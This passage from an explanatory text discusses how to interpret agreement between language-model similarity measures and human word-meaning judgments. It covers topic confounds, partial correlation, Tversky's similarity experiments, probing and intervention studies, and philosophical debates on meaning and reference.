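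A good written answer therefore doesn't validate the word's vector, and an unchanged cosine doesn't show that the model failed to detect the change in meaning. Someone who wants to use the vectors, for instance to group a word's uses in a historical archive, needs to test them with the readout they will use. Someone who wants ratings from a chatbot should test its answers with the prompt they will use, preferably on new items. Probabilities are better for measuring which words a model predicts in a given context, if the company makes them available and the comparison controls for word frequency.

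## What agreement with human judgments shows about a model's semantics

Researchers often treat agreement with human ratings as evidence that a model represents word meaning as people do. Apidianaki describes the usual reasoning, in which a high correlation between cosines and human judgments indicates a good vector space. Drawing a conclusion about meaning from this requires four more assumptions: that the correlation comes from meaning itself rather than something that accompanies it, that the ratings measure how people understand the words, that the model uses the information the cosine reflects, and that capturing similarity is enough to capture meaning.

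Psychologists discuss such inferences as questions of construct validity. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or a person's grasp of a word. A test is valid to the extent that evidence supports reading its scores as a measure of the construct. The scores should agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent evidence) and not depend on unrelated things, such as sentence length (discriminant evidence).

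The students' ratings in RAW-C largely agree with dictionaries, though neither can be treated as the truth about meaning. Trott and Bergen trained a simple classifier to predict from a pair's average rating whether dictionaries put the two uses under the same sense. It was right for 87% of held-out pairs, compared with 67% for always answering "different". For pairs with different senses, a second classifier separated homonyms from polysemous words 79% of the time, compared with 66% for always answering "polysemous".

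Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, recommend a similar check for models, which is to test them on many tasks. A word's conventional meaning does not depend on the task, so a system that captures it should do well on many of them.

### How topic alone can produce a correlation

Sentences that use a word in the same sense are usually about similar things, which is how a bag-of-words model scored above chance on WiC. But "bug" can mean an insect in a programmer's keyboard in one sentence and a fault in the programmer's code in another, even though both sentences are about computers. The table shows eight invented pairs of sentences containing "bug", with ratings from 0 to 4 and cosines from two imaginary models.

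| Pair | Meaning | Topic | Human rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same | Same | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Same | Same | 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 3 | Same | Same | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Same | Different | 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Different | Same | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | Different | Different | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 7 | Different | Different | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 8 | Different | Different | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

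A predictor that gives 1 when the topics match and 0 when they don't has a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with the ratings, although it doesn't use the word "bug". BERT's vectors for the target word reached a similar correlation, 0.52, on USim. Models A and B both correlate with the ratings at 0.41, so these scores give no reason to prefer either model.

Partial correlation measures how closely two things vary together once a third has been taken into account. For a model's cosines M, human ratings H and topic overlap T, it is

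r(M, H given T) = (r_MH − r_MT · r_HT) / √((1 − r_MT²)(1 − r_HT²))

Model A's cosines correlate with topic at 0.82, so the numerator of its partial correlation is 0.41 − 0.82 × 0.5 = 0. Topic can therefore explain all of model A's agreement with human judgments. Model B's cosines do not correlate with topic, so its partial correlation is 0.41/√0.75, or 0.47.

If topic is measured imperfectly, the correction removes only part of its effect. Suppose a model's cosines correlate perfectly with topic and reflect nothing else, and the true topic correlates with the ratings at 0.5. A researcher estimates topic by counting shared words, and this estimate correlates with the true topic at 0.8. The estimate should then correlate with the cosines at 0.8 and with the ratings at 0.4. Controlling for it leaves a partial correlation between the cosines and the ratings of 0.18/√(0.36 × 0.84), or 0.33, so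 the model would appear to track meaning when it tracks only topic. Controlling for topic can also remove some of the real agreement about meaning, since readers use the topic to work out what a word means.

Dealing with the problem when building the dataset is safer. If the dataset had two pairs of each of the four kinds instead of three, one, one and three, topic would no longer correlate with the ratings, and the topic predictor would score 0. Minimal pairs go further by keeping nearly the whole sentence the same. Even in RAW-C, the modifiers "fruit" and "furry" may be more similar than "fruit" and "wooden". Comparing static vectors for the modifiers alone would show how much of a model's score could come from this similarity.

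Grammar can cause the same problem as topic. "Runs" has an object in "she runs a company" but not in "she runs every morning", so a model sensitive only to grammar would still separate its two senses.

Bender and Koller describe two cases in which better-controlled data showed that BERT had used a shortcut. On a test of reasoning about arguments, BERT's good results fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the items, so that individual words no longer gave away the answer. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had relied on the words the two sentences shared, and it did worse than chance on items designed to make this shortcut fail.

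They also suspect a shortcut whenever a system exceeds inter-annotator agreement. It is reasonable to look for one in that case, but as the SCWS calculation showed, a model can also exceed inter-annotator agreement without a shortcut.

### What the ratings measure

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed that people judge similarity by comparing features. In his contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

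S(a, b) = θ · f(A ∩ B) − α · f(A − B) − β · f(B − A)

where A and B are the two sets of features and f measures how prominent a set of features is. The first term is for shared features, the second for features that only a has, and the third for features that only b has. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task.

If α is larger than β, the similarity depends on the order of the comparison. Suppose North Korea and China share features worth 4, North Korea has distinctive features worth 2, and China has distinctive features worth 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1 − 1.2 = 1.8. The similarity of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.4 = 0.6.

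Tversky found such asymmetries among Israeli students. Sixty-six of 69 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Two groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed for the second group. Ratings were higher on average when the more prominent country came second.

Cosine can't reproduce such asymmetries, but this probably matters little for most tests of words in context, because raters judge how similar two uses are to each other. The contrast model predicts no asymmetry for judgments of this kind, and Tversky considered symmetry a useful approximation in many situations.

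Whether a model agrees with people also depends on how the researchers worded the question. Tversky asked 30 people which pair of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another 30 which pair was more different, and 70% also chose the two Germanys. People seem to give more weight to shared features when judging similarity than when judging difference, and they knew more about both the similarities and the differences between the Germanys. A single cosine per pair can't match both sets of answers, because the pair with the higher cosine always has the lower cosine distance.

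Tversky also argued that similarity depends on the other items people are considering. When he asked people whether Sweden, Poland or Hungary was most like Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky attributed the change to people grouping Norway with Sweden and Austria with Hungary.

A simpler explanation is that people who favoured a Nordic country split between Sweden and Norway. Norway received 26% of the choices, which could account for most of Sweden's 35-point drop. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated Tversky's experiments with larger samples and found the same kind of shift, averaging 4.75 percentage points. They found no effect when they had people rank all the options, which prevents vote-splitting from affecting the result.

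Another of Tversky's experiments avoided this problem by having people rate pairs instead of choosing between options. They gave neighbouring countries higher similarity ratings when the list mixed European and American pairs than when all the pairs came from one continent. The effect was only just significant (p < 0.05), but it is a reason to be careful when combining ratings from different lists. For instance, adding homonyms to a dataset of polysemous words might lead people to rate the polysemous senses as more similar.

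### When the average matches nobody

Benchmarks usually compare a model with average ratings, which can misrepresent people who disagree systematically. Suppose half the raters give three pairs of uses the ratings 4, 3 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 3 and 4. The averages are 2, 3 and 2. A model has to rank the second pair highest to match these averages, although no rater did.

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) looked for such groups among 1,799 people. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and then answered them all again. Their two answers matched 88% of the time, so the answers were not random. A statistical method that weighs the number of groups against how well they explain the answers found 5 to 13 groups per animal and 9 to 19 per politician,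 in samples of up to 100 people.

Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50%, which they interpret as two random people being equally likely to agree or disagree. This figure is hard to interpret because it can't be a simple rate of agreement. If a share p of people choose the first of two answers, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50%, yet the reported agreement for some words is as low as 33%.

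The groups don't necessarily attach different meanings to the word, either. Two people who know what a penguin is may still compare it with different animals, one with a chicken because both are birds and the other with a seal because both swim. *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* found subgroups with different criteria for most of the eight everyday categories it examined, but the criteria were strongly correlated. Averages are often a good summary in such cases. A researcher can check this by scoring the model separately against each group of raters.

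### Information in a vector, and whether the model uses it

Researchers often find out what a vector contains by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from it, as Nair and colleagues did for word senses. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, in which researchers change the vector and measure the effect on the model's output.

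Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, combined the two methods. They trained a linear probe on vectors from BERT's last layer, identified the directions it relied on, and removed them. For a vector h and a direction w of length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

If h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), removing the component of h along w gives h′ = (0, 4), which loses any information in the first coordinate. They trained a new probe on the changed vectors and repeated the process until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words from the changed vectors, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

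| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, if any | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

The probe could usually detect from BERT's vectors whether a word began a phrase, yet removing this information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it badly. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much BERT's predictions depended on each property.

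The word predictions in the table are so accurate because BERT's input included the words it had to predict. When those words were hidden, as they mostly are in training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 for removing random directions. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The experiment shows that a good probe result is weak evidence that BERT uses phrase boundaries, but it doesn't rule out that BERT uses them.

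In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) used intervention to study something closer to word meaning. They used the RAW-C nouns, which follow their modifiers, so a left-to-right model can use the modifier when it computes the noun's vector. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, can add information about the modifier to the vector for "lamb". In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, one head in the third layer directed an average of 76% of its attention to the modifier. During training, this head and a neighbouring one increased their attention to the modifier at about the same time as the model's cosines began to match human ratings.

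A head that always attends to the previous word would show the same pattern, so Rivière and Trott measured how much each head attended to preceding words in general. They also inserted extra words, as in "gaseous kind of atmosphere", and tested sentences in which a verb determines the noun's meaning. The small model's heads performed poorly with these changes, but several heads in a 410-million-parameter model still attended to the informative word.

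Disabling the selected heads reduced the vectors' agreement with human ratings, particularly in the small model. This is evidence that the heads help build the modifier's meaning into the noun's vector. It doesn't show that the model later uses that information, because the experiment measured agreement with ratings, not the model's predictions. A test of this could disable the same heads and check whether "It flew away" is still more probable after "fruit bat" than after "wooden bat".

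### Similarity, reference and truth

The similarities between a model's word vectors may not determine what its words refer to, even if they match people's judgments exactly and the model uses them. Suppose a model represents north as (0, 1), east as (1, 0), south as (0, −1) and west as (−1, 0). Opposite directions have a cosine of −1 and neighbouring ones a cosine of 0. Swapping the vectors for "east" and "west" leaves every cosine the same, so no similarity test on these four words could detect the swap.

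Adding more words helps distinguish "east" from "west", because "sunrise" should be closer to "east". But this still only relates words to other words. Similarity also doesn't determine whether a model's statements are true. A model could rightly place the logicians Peano and Gödel close together and still credit Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete.

Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which concerns something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two people on separate islands and learns to predict their messages. It then cuts the cable and passes for one of them in small talk. Later, the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented. The octopus has never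 seen a coconut or a rope and can't identify either, so it can only send a reply that worked after similar messages.

This argument applies however much text a model is trained on, because no amount of text supplies the missing connection. Bender and Koller compare the octopus with a model trained on Java code alone, with no data showing what the programs do when run. They accept that neural networks capture semantic similarity, but call it "only a weak reflection of actual meaning". By their definition, a perfect correlation with human ratings would not show that a model had learned meaning.

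The argument applies only to systems trained purely on form. Bender and Koller allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from code that includes tests of its own results. Many current chatbots have also been trained on images and human feedback, so the octopus doesn't fully represent them. The story is now less accurate as a prediction of behaviour. When Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2 for advice on fighting off a bear with some sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots produce far more sensible advice, but this doesn't refute a definition of meaning that requires a connection to the world.

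Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject that definition. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", although the first has no clear object in the world and the second can't have one. Nobody has considered every possible postage stamp, but people can recognize one that is made of glass, is larger than a house or exists only online, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. On this view, a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts, and reference is one optional part of that role.

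A model could learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, which therefore contains evidence about them, much as the moon's movements contain evidence about gravity. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a text-only model recovered much of the geometry of colours, and another in which a few examples were enough to align a model's structure with the real one. In the compass case, two examples would be enough, because once the model has north and east right, the cosines determine the other two directions.

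Piantadosi and Hill argue that researchers can't determine what a word means in a model from the model's training data and architecture, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. If they are right, comparing similarities is a sensible way to study meaning. Cosine similarity captures only a small part of those relations, though. It can show that "stamp" and "letter" are close, but not that the stamp goes on the letter and the sender pays for it.

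In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) accept that meaning requires reference but deny that reference requires contact with the thing itself. Suppose all Luke knows of Peano comes from a sentence wrongly crediting Peano with proving arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, who did prove it. The name refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name would refer to nobody, because the ants have no such link to Peano.

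Many people likewise can't tell an elm from a beech, yet their word "elm" still refers to elms. A model's training text comes from the same community of speakers as Luke's sentence, so the history of the model's words might connect them to the world, even though the model has no access to that history.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't consider this decisive, because a model might not belong to the community in the right way, or might lack even the minimal intention to use words as others do. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers. If they are right about reference, in-context benchmarks have little bearing on it. Luke's beliefs about Peano are badly wrong, but his word "Peano" still refers to him. A model's words could likewise refer even if its vectors were poor, and good vectors would not be enough to make them refer.

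*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. It also reports Ellie Pavlick's view that this philosophical question is partly empirical. She wants researchers to examine whether models' representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide.

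### What scores and errors can establish

Agreement with human judgments is still informative, because a high score on a well-controlled test rules out particular explanations. On RAW-C, a static embedding can't produce any correlation, and a word's overall frequency can't explain why some of its uses seem closer than others. Matching the sentences removes most of the influence of topic and grammar.

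Rivière and Trott found that cosine similarity explained 15% of the variance in the RAW-C noun ratings for the smallest Pythia model and 60% for one with 6.9 billion parameters. The larger model's vectors must therefore change with the modifier in ways that largely follow people's judgments. The gains slowed with size, since the 410-million-parameter model already reached 52%. Each figure comes from the model's best layer, chosen using the same ratings, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

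A model's systematic errors can be more informative than its score. Models A and B had equal correlations with the ratings of "bug", but they ranked the two pairs in which topic and meaning conflict in opposite orders. Model A gave 0.8 to the pair with the same topic and different meanings, and 0.6 to the pair with the same meaning and different topics. Model B gave them 0.7 and 0.9, respectively, which is the order people would choose. A benchmark with many such pairs, scored separately, could distinguish the models without any statistical correction.

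A model's errors still need a separate explanation. On RAW-C, for example, they could reflect either sense categories in people's minds or ordinary noise in the cosine similarities.

Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Timkey and van Schijndel raised BERT's and GPT-2's agreement with human ratings by standardizing the vectors, so the earlier low scores were partly due to the use of cosine similarity. A model's written answers can also mislead. With the first prompt that Bollepally and colleagues tried, the distances between sarcastic sentences in Llama's ratings correlated at 0.007 with those in people's ratings. Llama might fail to recognize sarcasm, but with 3 billion parameters it might also be bad at using a ten-point scale. The same study found that models generally matched people less well on the altered sentences, such as "eat the bullet". People may also rate nonsense less consistently,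 which would explain some of the gap.

A researcher can narrow down the cause by trying other layers and similarity measures, and by checking how well two separate groups of people agree on the same items. If the people agree but every combination of layer and measure scores poorly, the next step is to train a probe. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model can't be using information that a probe fails to find. But a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so a more flexible probe is worth trying before concluding that the model doesn't make the distinction.
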